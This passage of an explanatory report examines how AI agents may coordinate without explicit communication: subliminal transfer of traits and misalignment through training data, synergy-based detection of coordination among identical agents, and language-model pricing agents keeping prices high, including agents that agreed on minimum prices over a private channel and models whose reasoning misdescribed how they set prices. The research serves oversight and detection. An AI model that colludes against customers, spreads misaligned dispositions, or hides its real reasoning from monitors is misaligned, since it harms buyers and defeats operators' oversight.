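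Transfer also depends on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, Qwen students named the wolf in about 50% of answers when they had the same system prompt in training and testing. Without a system prompt in testing, they named it in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%. When the system prompt in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT, they named it in 98%.

The effect could still cause harm even if it is an artifact, as Nief and colleagues call it, because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original GPT-4.1 result depended on LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer under full training with a strengthened version of the effect.

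The requirement for a shared starting model has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals are very simple traits. The misalignment results suggest that broader dispositions can also pass, but a disposition is much simpler than a detailed plan.

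### What this means for coordination

The dataset is a channel from teacher to student, even though no reader can see the information its numbers carry. Neither model has to intend this. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with teachers that had acquired their trait through fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't depend on the system prompt used in the cat experiment, which might seem to ask for a hidden message because it tells the teacher to let its love of cats show.

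Training on meaningless data can change a model's traits even without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on random numbers but excluded some of them from the training signal. They chose which numbers to exclude by predicting how each would affect the model's favourite animal, and this changed the animal it named. They describe the work as preliminary, but it suggests that a hidden influence in a dataset does not prove that a model put it there.

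In subliminal learning, the teacher and student do not adjust their actions to one another, so it is not coordination in itself. Running agents could use it to exchange messages only if somebody trained one on the other's output. Prompts may offer a more direct route. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites a study in which a related kind of subliminal prompting spread biases from agent to agent.

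The effect could still matter for coordination later, because many agents that learned from the same teacher might share a leaning their operator never chose, and so make similar choices without exchanging anything. This is a conjecture, since the experiments tested students one at a time. A person or model could also use the effect deliberately, but Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

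### Checks that remain when reading fails

Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from. Developers could record which model generated each dataset and which base model that model was built from. They could then test the generating model for misalignment before training on its data, and take particular care when the model being trained shares its base model.

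The record should also include models that only graded the data. In another experiment by Askin and colleagues, the students wrote all the text themselves, so a record of who wrote it would not have included the misaligned teacher. The teacher only scored how likely it would have been to write the same words, but the students' misalignment rate still reached 67.2%, higher than when they trained on the teacher's own answers.

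**Tests of the student.** A developer can compare the student with a control that trained on similar data from a neutral teacher. The questions need to cover more than the teacher's trait, because the student may pick up a different one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) studied preferences for colours, cities and animals in five open models. In 75% of their evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. For example, after training on data from a teacher that preferred vermilion, a student became only about 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion" but tens of thousands of times as likely to answer "red", which had started from a very low probability.

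The tests should also use the system prompts that the student had in training, since the wolf preference in Nief and colleagues' study almost disappeared without them. Even this may not be enough. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating on a grading script. After training on these examples alone, its misalignment rate was about 7%, similar to the rate before training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the rate rose to 16%, but only when the prompt included a particular instruction that had accompanied the cheating examples. A developer who tested a model trained only on the cheating examples, or tested the final model with an ordinary prompt, would have missed the increase.

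A model can sometimes help recover hidden traits from data that people cannot interpret. Hu and colleagues developed a method that searches for the system prompt most likely to have produced a dataset. It first finds a set of numbers that works like a prompt, then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number lists from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw examples from the data and proposed prompts over many rounds, did not name it in any of its 20 runs.

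The method sometimes found the trait even when a student did not learn it, so a developer could use the method to spot the risk before training starts. But both this method and any search for the trait in the student's activations require access to the model's internals.

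## Telling coordination from similarity in groups of identical agents

Copies of one model can act alike without responding to one another, so an operator who finds many agents doing the same thing cannot conclude that they agreed on it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which Claude agents acted alike. When 30 agents started work on a shared game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". According to Anthropic, only the model, the software around it and the context distinguish one agent from another, so when all three are similar, the agents act alike even if they have a huge range of options.

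Identical agents can cause trouble together without a plan. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other means to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent separately having the same bad idea would be enough to cause this traffic, though someone who saw only the traffic might suspect a coordinated attack.

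Similarity helps agents in some tasks and hurts them in others. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play one-round games without communicating, and told each copy only that the other player was the same model. Many models did well in games that reward both players for making the same choice. In games that reward them for choosing differently, several open models scored below −0.5 on a scale from −1 (the worst joint result) to +1 (the best), because both copies tended to pick the same option. Success in a matching game is therefore weak evidence of coordination, and a better test is a task that agents fail when they all act alike.

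### A game that identical agents lose

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a task of this kind. In every round, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, then learn only whether the sum of their guesses was above or below a hidden target. They cannot exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many players there are.

In a web summary of the same title, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. The sum is 50 if they all guess 5 and 60 if they all guess 6, so agents that always change their guesses together will swing between too low and too high. To win, they have to guess differently, for example with five agents guessing 5 and five guessing 6.

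Riedl compared three prompts, all of which told the agents to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range still open. The plain prompt added nothing else. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt, named after the psychologists' term for reasoning about other minds, kept the personas and asked each agent to consider what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing. It also told agents to adjust their guesses to complement the group.

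In the theory-of-mind prompt, Riedl instructed agents to complement the others, which is close to asking for the behaviour the study was meant to detect. No prompt assigned an agent the role of guessing high or low, so a division of roles could still be emergent.

He ran 200 games per prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then 100 per prompt with each of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 235B.

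### What two agents reveal together

Riedl's measure builds on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about an outcome Y, and H(Y|A) the uncertainty that remains once somebody knows the choice of agent A. The mutual information is then

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

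When there are two equally likely outcomes, the mutual information between A's choice and the outcome is 1 bit if the choice always determines the outcome, and 0 if the choice doesn't change the odds.

Two agents can carry information about an outcome in different ways. Redundant information is available from either agent alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together:

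I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

The information that A alone gives about Y, I(A; Y), is the redundant part plus the part unique to A, and the same goes for B. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers must define one of the parts separately. A common choice is to set the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y).

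Suppose agent A tosses a fair coin to choose "high" or "low", and agent B copies A. The outcome Y is whether A chose "high". Either choice alone reveals the outcome, so I(A; Y) and I(B; Y) are both 1 bit, and knowing both choices still gives only 1 bit. The redundant part is the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y), which is 1 bit. Each unique part is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the synergistic part is 1 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

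Now suppose that each agent tosses its own coin and the outcome is whether their choices differ, a rule known as exclusive-or. If A chose "high", B is equally likely to have chosen "high" or "low", so A's choice alone gives no information about the outcome, and neither does B's. The redundant and unique parts are therefore all 0. The two choices together determine the outcome, so the whole bit is synergistic.

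Neither quantity directly measures coordination. In the copying example, B adjusted its choice to A's, but there was no synergy. In the exclusive-or example, there was one bit of synergy even though the agents ignored each other, all of which came from the rule linking their choices to the outcome.

Riedl's tests instead follow a group over time. His pairwise test measures how much information two agents' current guesses together provide about their next guesses that neither provides alone. Another test measures how well three agents' current guesses predict the group's next error, the distance between the sum and the target. A separate test checks whether some agents consistently guess higher than others or change their guesses at a different pace.

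### Ruling out chance

Short records can make unrelated agents look connected. Suppose two agents each make choices by tossing their own fair coin, and an investigator sees only two rounds. A quarter of the time, both agents will change their choice between rounds. Each agent's choice then perfectly predicts the other's in the record, and the estimated mutual information is one bit, although the true value is zero.

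Riedl therefore shuffled the record of each game many times and recalculated the scores each time. One kind of shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. The sum stays the same, but an agent that usually guessed high no longer does. Another kind cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and rearranges them, which keeps each round's guesses together but disrupts the order of the rounds. If the real score is higher than almost all of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Riedl also subtracted the median shuffled score from the real one to correct for the upward bias.

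A comparison of this kind can rule out only the causes of similarity that it reproduces. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 language models often gave similar answers to open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts. They found that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, though some remained after accounting for this.

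Riedl's agents get the same feedback and mostly the same prompt. After "too high", they all tend to guess lower, which creates a pattern over time even if no agent takes the others into account. Shuffling the rounds breaks up this pattern as well as any coordination, so a high score could reflect shared feedback alone. To check for this, Riedl simulated agents that only do binary search and measured how the language models' behaviour differed from theirs.

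### What the prompts produced

GPT-4.1 groups solved the game about equally often with all three prompts, but their behaviour differed between prompts. With the plain prompt, 37% of groups showed significant pairwise synergy, yet the guesses of three agents were almost useless for predicting the group's next error. Riedl interprets this as short-lived correlation without a shared direction. Adding personas raised the share of groups with pairwise synergy to 44% and made the differences between agents more consistent, but the group's error remained just as hard to predict.

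Agents with the theory-of-mind prompt differed from one another the most, and three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error. Riedl concludes that only this prompt produced groups that were both differentiated and directed at a common goal. In one such group, an agent chose 8 to "cover the lower part" in case another agent picked 9 or 10.

The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Only 18% of the theory-of-mind groups showed significant pairwise synergy, the lowest share of the three types of group. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and compared the agents with his simulated binary searchers, only the theory-of-mind groups had significant synergy (p = 0.025). This comparison is more relevant because it removes the pattern that shared feedback would produce by itself. However, it is one modest result among many tests. When Riedl kept the three categories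 but used a simpler correction for trends over time, the theory-of-mind groups were the only ones without significant synergy.

A group's error can also be predictable without the group getting closer to the target, for example if it swings regularly between too high and too low. The theory-of-mind groups did not win more often, as they should have if they had coordinated much better. Riedl did find that groups with both more redundancy and more synergy were more likely to win (p = 0.014), though neither predicted success on its own. In his view, a group needs both a common direction and agents that contribute different things.

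The other models varied widely:

| Model | Games solved (plain / persona / theory of mind) | Groups with significant differences between agents (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | 86% / 92% / 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | 68% / 77% / 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | 64% / 77% / 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | 89% / 94% / 97% |

Llama 3.1 8B provides the clearest evidence that different behaviour is not enough to solve the game. Its agents differed significantly from one another in at least 80% of groups but solved few games. Qwen3 agents could reason in circles when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because they did not realise that the other players' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

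*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in the same game, including versions that revealed the size of the error. When the sum was off by 10, human groups typically corrected it by about 8 and model groups by about 14, which sent the models past the target. In large groups, 19% of people kept the same guess throughout a game with numerical feedback, so fewer players had to coordinate. No model agent kept the same guess throughout. Mixing different models made the guesses more varied but did not improve the results.

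These findings don't necessarily contradict Riedl's, since an agent can tend to guess higher than the others and still change its guess every round. But they suggest that the roles he detected are much less stable than those of people who keep the same guess from round to round.

### How far an operator could rely on the measure

The method needs a lot of data. If an investigator sorts each guess into "high" or "low", two agents have four possible combinations in one round and four in the next, so there are 16 possible transitions. A ten-round game gives only nine observations for estimating how common each transition is. With three categories, there are 81 possible transitions. About 23% of Riedl's GPT-4.1 games ended before round ten, and successful groups had the shortest records because the game stopped when they won.

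Synergy is especially easy to overestimate because researchers calculate it from several other estimates, each with its own error. In the brain data analyzed in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026), correcting for bias roughly halved the estimate of total information, from 242 to 115 bits, but reduced the estimate of synergy by two thirds, from about 73 to 24 bits.

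Riedl's results also reflect this difficulty. One test checked whether the group's error predicted its own future better than the individual agents did. About 3.5% of GPT-4.1 groups were significant on their own, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The combined result for all 600 groups was highly significant, so there may be a slight tendency across many games, but an operator could not use this test to pick out one coordinated group.

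A small group of colluding agents would be even harder to find. Riedl and Rosas note that the full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents, which is why Riedl examined pairs and took the median. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If seven of them coordinated and the other three acted alone, only 21 pairs would contain two coordinating agents. If the other 24 pairs scored 0, the median would be 0 too. An operator looking for collusion would have to examine the highest-scoring pairs and allow for some of the 45 scoring highly by chance.

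Agents' habits can also create false synergy. Suppose two unrelated agents each repeat their last choice, and each choice is equally likely to be high or low. Either agent's current choice gives 1 bit of information about the pair's next choices, and both together give 2 bits. The usual rule counts 1 bit as redundant, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, even though the agents are unrelated. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can find redundancy between unrelated sources. A shuffle corrects for this only if it preserves each agent's habits and breaks any link between the agents, for example by shifting one agent's record in time.

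More data will not remove every confounder. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) notes that mutual information cannot by itself distinguish direct interaction from a common input or from structure that the prompt creates. Riedl assigned prompts at random, so he can attribute differences between conditions to the prompts, but this does not establish how one agent's behaviour affected another's.

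Investigators can test this more directly by blocking the suspected communication channel. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents arithmetic tasks and a place to save intermediate results. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. In one run, the halves were 34 and 39, and the correct answer was their product, 1,326. The prompts did not mention other agents or reveal that all four saved to the same place.

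With GPT-6 Astra, both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. This never happened when the researchers gave each agent a private store that looked identical. A second team member rebuilt the experiment independently and got 47 and 0. This is strong evidence that the agents used each other's results, and it required no estimate of synergy. The test worked because the researchers already knew which channel to cut and could repeat the task.

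The same study also shows how similarity can be mistaken for coordination. Abrahamsson and colleagues initially counted a run as coordinated if any agent read a value that another had written. In one version, 17 of 50 runs with GPT-5 nano met this standard. But the agents had mostly chosen the same names for their entries, such as "calc" and "temp", and so had overwritten each other's values by accident. When the researchers counted only entries under names that the reading agent had not used itself, the number of coordinated runs fell from 17 to 2.

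A test that establishes coordination does not show its purpose. Mutual information depends on how often events occur together, not on what they mean. The exclusive-or example has one bit of synergy whether the outcome is a repaired program or a customer paying too much. The combination of shared direction and different contributions that was associated with success in Riedl's game could be just as useful to agents working against their operator.

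Searching only for synergy could also miss harmful coordination that works by copying. In Anthropic's pricing game, for example, agents matched each other's prices to the penny, which would tend to appear as redundancy.

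## Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement

Prices are public, so agents that set them can respond to one another without exchanging messages. If each agent expects its rivals to match a price cut, all of them may keep their prices high, and customers pay more even though nobody agreed to this. Tacit coordination is also easier to assess in pricing than in most other settings, because researchers can calculate what competing sellers would charge in a simulated market and compare the agents' prices with that benchmark.

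### Competitive and joint-profit prices

Suppose that two firms sell similar products and have no costs. In each round, a firm sells

12 − 2*p* + *q*

units, where *p* is its own price and *q* is its rival's. The firm's profit is *p*(12 − 2*p* + *q*). For any given rival price, this is highest when 12 − 4*p* + *q* = 0, so the firm's best reply is *p* = 3 + *q*/4. If both firms charge 4, each is already making its best reply, since 3 + 4/4 = 4. Each sells 8 units and earns 32. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, and they use it as the competitive benchmark.

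Both firms could earn more. If they charge the same price *p*, each sells 12 − *p* units and earns *p*(12 − *p*), which is highest at a price of 6, where each earns 36. But each firm then has a reason to undercut the other. If one firm lowers its price to 4.50 while its rival still charges 6, it sells 9 units and earns 40.50, and the rival's profit falls to 27.

The collusion index shows how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the highest joint profit:

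index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (highest joint profit − competitive profit)

All three profits are per firm. At a price of 5, each firm sells 7 units and earns 35, so the index is (35 − 32)/(36 − 32) = 0.75. The index is above 0.5 even though the price is halfway between 4 and 6, because profit rises more slowly as the price approaches 6.

The threat of punishment can keep the price at 5. A firm that cuts its price to 4.25, its best reply, earns about 36.1 in that round, a gain of 1.1. If both firms then charge 4 for one round before returning to 5, the firm earns 3 less in that round than it would have at 5, so the cut is unprofitable. At a price of 6, one round of punishment would not be enough, because the firm would gain 4.50 from the cut and then lose only 4.

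### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn such threats by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every round, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often over time.

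In the basic version, two programs each chose from 15 prices and stored only the prices from the previous round. They could not communicate and started with no information about the market. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, generally continuing each one until neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across settings. In the version they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

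A high index could also mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs without memory kept output low, and prices therefore high, even though they could not punish a rival for its past actions. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested programs without memory and programs that gave little weight to future profit. Both kinds priced almost competitively. The index fell to 0.16 for the programs that gave little weight to future profit, and rounding to the 15 available prices could by itself produce an index of about 0.12.

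In a forced-deviation test, the researchers waited until two programs had settled on their prices, then made one cut its price for a single round before letting it choose freely again. The other program cut its price in response, and both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. When the starting price was 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had been forced to cut its price made less profit than if it had kept its price.

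With typical settings, these programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take years in a market where prices change every few minutes. Their strategies were also specific to the partner they trained with. When the researchers paired each trained program with a new partner, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

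### Language models in the same market

Language models don't need this long training, because they already know a good deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the market Calvano and colleagues had used, for 300 rounds per run. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for up to the last 100 rounds, and it could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise the user's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a program.

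The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the goal, while the other encouraged the agent to explore and reminded it that it would usually sell more by pricing below its competitor. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge.

The result also held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-profit price of 1.92. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under full collusion, so the index was 0.43. If both firms had always charged 1.79, they would have earned about 32.5 each and the index would have been 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied considerably between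 firms, rounds or runs, and the agents were much worse at colluding than one would expect from the average price.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were about avoiding one. The researchers then went back to early rounds of the finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid price wars. The agent set prices 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Plans to undercut the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. This is good evidence that what the agents wrote affected their prices, though the effect was small.

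The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. When a competitor lowered its price by 10 cents, agents with the first prompt lowered theirs by about 1 cent in the next round, and those with the second by about 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with punishment. But firms also follow each other's prices when they compete. In the worked example, a firm that cared only about its profit in the current round would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its price by 2.5 cents.

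*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether prices stay high when the sellers differ, as they usually do in real markets. Most of the agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1. The prompts told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to care about immediate profit.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
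|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
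| Five patient agents | 3% |

The short-sighted pairs easily found the competitive price, so the patient pairs probably did not charge more because they were unable to find it. Differences in goals, data or type of program reduced the effect, but a difference in model size did not. In the mixed-size pairs, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The figures for different numbers of sellers are harder to compare because the competitive price depends on the number of sellers.

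Data from a real market also suggest that similarity matters. Keppo and colleagues cite the study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing software raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

### Agents with and without a private channel

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10. Each agent's task was to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

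Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Matching is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum price, because identical agents tend to act alike and sellers with the same costs often charge the same price when they compete hard. If all the agents had charged 10.01, the matching would have done customers little harm. The case for collusion depends on how far the matched price is above 10 and how the other agents respond when one undercuts them.

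### Bans and penalties

An operator might hope to prevent collusion by forbidding it in the prompt. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a market where firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. Two agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products. The main concern was that they would divide the market, with each firm dominating one product.

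Some specialisation is normal if each firm has lower costs for a different product. The researchers therefore calculated how specialised the firms and how concentrated the markets would be under competition, then measured how far the actual levels exceeded these. They rated collusion as severe if specialisation was more than 150% above its competitive level, if concentration was more than 80% above its competitive level, or if both exceeded somewhat lower limits.

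The study compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs each. The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with the same model or a different one.

- **No rules:** collusion was severe in 50% of runs.
- **A ban in the prompt:** the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the agents. Collusion was severe in 44.4% of runs.
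- **Penalties:** a program checked the firms' output for signs of coordination and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Collusion was severe in 5.6% of runs.

The small improvement with the ban could easily be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ban lowered the average collusion score of Grok-4 Fast pairs from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60. Prompts can sometimes help, since Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini agents in their market did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion. But an operator cannot assume a ban will work without testing it on the particular model and market.

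The penalties had a large effect, but this is weaker evidence of reduced harm to customers than it seems. The program that imposed them relied partly on the same two measures, specialisation and concentration, that the researchers used to score the runs. It also sent the firms notices advising them to diversify. The agents could have followed this advice by making both products but still too little of each. Total profit fell by 16% compared with the runs without rules, but fines may account for part of that. A more convincing test would measure total output or the prices customers pay.

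The threat of penalties also did not prevent most violations. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the agents mostly changed their behavior after a penalty.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, to deter collusion, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. In their worked example, firms that charge 5 instead of 4 each earn an extra 3 per round. If an authority catches them in one round out of four, the penalty has to be at least 12.

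The form of the penalty also matters. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that damages grow with the size and duration of the overcharge, whereas a fixed fine does not. At a price of 5, a firm would recover a single fine of 30 after ten rounds. Damages equal to the overcharge would cost each firm more than it gains, at 7 per round, because it sells 7 units at 1 too much.

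### Detecting collusion when costs and demand are unknown

In all these experiments, the researchers created the market, so they could calculate the competitive price. An outside investigator usually has to estimate it, and a small error can change the result completely.

Suppose the firms in the worked example charge 5, but each unit costs them *c* to make. The best reply becomes *p* = 3 + *q*/4 + *c*/2, and the competitive price becomes 4 + 2*c*/3. If *c* is 1.50, the competitive price is 5. A price of 5 then gives an index of 0 instead of 0.75, and an investigator who sees only prices cannot tell the two cases apart.

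Unknown demand causes the same problem. If each firm has no costs but sells 15 − 2*p* + *q* units, the competitive price is again 5. Sales figures would help here, since each firm would sell 10 units instead of 7. But an investigator needs sales figures at several prices to estimate how customers respond to prices, and firms that collude successfully may rarely change theirs.

The forced-deviation test doesn't require a competitive benchmark, but it can also mislead. Suppose both firms charge the competitive price of 4 and an investigator makes one of them cut its price to 3. The other firm's best reply is 3.75. The first firm then replies with about 3.94, and both are soon back at 4. An observer would see a price cut, a response and a return to the old price, although neither firm had punished the other.

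A very large response would be more suspicious, but the investigator can't tell how large a normal response is without knowing the demand. The most telling result in Calvano and colleagues' test was that, after small forced cuts, both programs went below the forced price before returning to their old high price. Competing firms in the worked example would not do this, because each would lower its price by only a quarter of a rival's cut from 4.

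The test also requires control over at least one agent. Fish and colleagues could return to any round of a finished run, change one thing and see what happened, which investigators can't do in a real market. They can look for naturally occurring price cuts instead, but then they have to work out why each one happened. A rival may match a cut because the cut suggests that costs have fallen, rather than as punishment.

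A company that tests its own agent is in a better position, because it knows its costs and sees its sales. It can temporarily lower its price and check whether profit rises or falls over the following weeks. If profit rises, the agent was simply charging too much. If the rivals' response makes the cut unprofitable, the agent may have learned to keep its price high to avoid that response.

Reading the agents' reasoning can help detect collusion, but it is not enough. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. They measured separately how accurately a model's reasoning described its intentions and how accurately it described the way the model reached its price. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model that most accurately described how it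 reached its prices also charged more than the competitive price. A monitor might therefore catch the first model from its stated intent, but it could not conclude from accurate reasoning that a price was competitive.

### Whether high prices without communication are collusion

Economists disagree about how much an investigator has to prove to establish collusion. Calvano and colleagues follow Joseph Harrington, who requires not just high prices but a system of rewards and punishments that keeps firms from lowering them. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to. Keppo and colleagues also focus on prices, not on what happens inside the agents.

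The narrower definition is better for understanding what the agents are doing. If two agents charge high prices because each has failed to find the competitive price, they are not coordinating, and better models might solve the problem. Agents that have learned to punish price cuts could become more effective at keeping prices high as they improve. Under the narrower definition, the evidence of coordination is strong for the Q-learning programs and suggestive but incomplete for language models.

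Collusion between pricing agents seems to depend on market conditions. Q-learning programs colluded less when a competitor entered and left at random, with an index below 0.60, and five language model agents stayed close to the competitive price. These results give some support to the objection that the high prices could be an artefact of the simulations, where markets are simple, the same few sellers meet hundreds of times, and they often use the same model. But the results don't suggest that collusion occurs only in simulations, and many real markets also have two or three main sellers that watch each other's prices every day.

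The prompt might also be responsible. In a separate experiment, Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item of known value, and one sentence in the prompt largely determined whether the outcome looked like collusion. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value on average. Those whose prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%, close to what competition would produce.

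The pricing results are less sensitive to wording. Prices stayed high when the prompt encouraged undercutting, and they hardly changed when Fish and colleagues added that early profit is better than late profit. But all these prompts asked for profit over many periods, and Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents priced competitively. High prices may therefore require agents to focus on the long run, but an ordinary business would ask for that, so an operator could cause the problem with an instruction that looks reasonable.

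### How competition law treats it

Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between competitors. According to Calvano and colleagues, authorities have been fairly lenient towards tacit collusion, partly because they thought it was very difficult for people to achieve and partly because a remedy is hard to devise. In a separate article, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue that programs that only help firms collude raise no really new legal issue. The difficult case is a program that learns to collude by itself.

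On this view, the agents in Anthropic's game that negotiated minimum prices are closer to a traditional cartel than those that matched public prices, even if customers paid the same in both cases. The law may also apply to the conditions that make tacit collusion easier. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information sharing between competitors.

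Responsibility is another problem, because a firm may not know what its agent has learned. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and its answer was no. A cautious business could get the same answer and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high. US officials have indicated that ignorance will not be an excuse. Daniel Glad, who oversees criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

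Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market, which earlier cartel investigators could never do with a human manager. This might let them act against tacit collusion with less risk of punishing innocent firms. But they would probably need the competitors' programs too. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, programs that colluded with a familiar partner competed much harder at first against a new one, so a short test of one firm's program without its usual competitors could make it look harmless.

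## Moltbook: agents' posts and the people behind them

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents only, laid out like Reddit. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, proposed secret languages and declared humans obsolete. Screenshots spread across social media, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Anyone could read the posts, and most were in plain language, but nobody could tell from a post whether an agent or a person had come up with it.

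### How an agent came to post

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to its owner's files and programs. The owner can describe the agent's character in a text file, which the software loads whenever the agent starts. As Lewis (2026) notes in *Autoreflection*, the standard version of this file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone."

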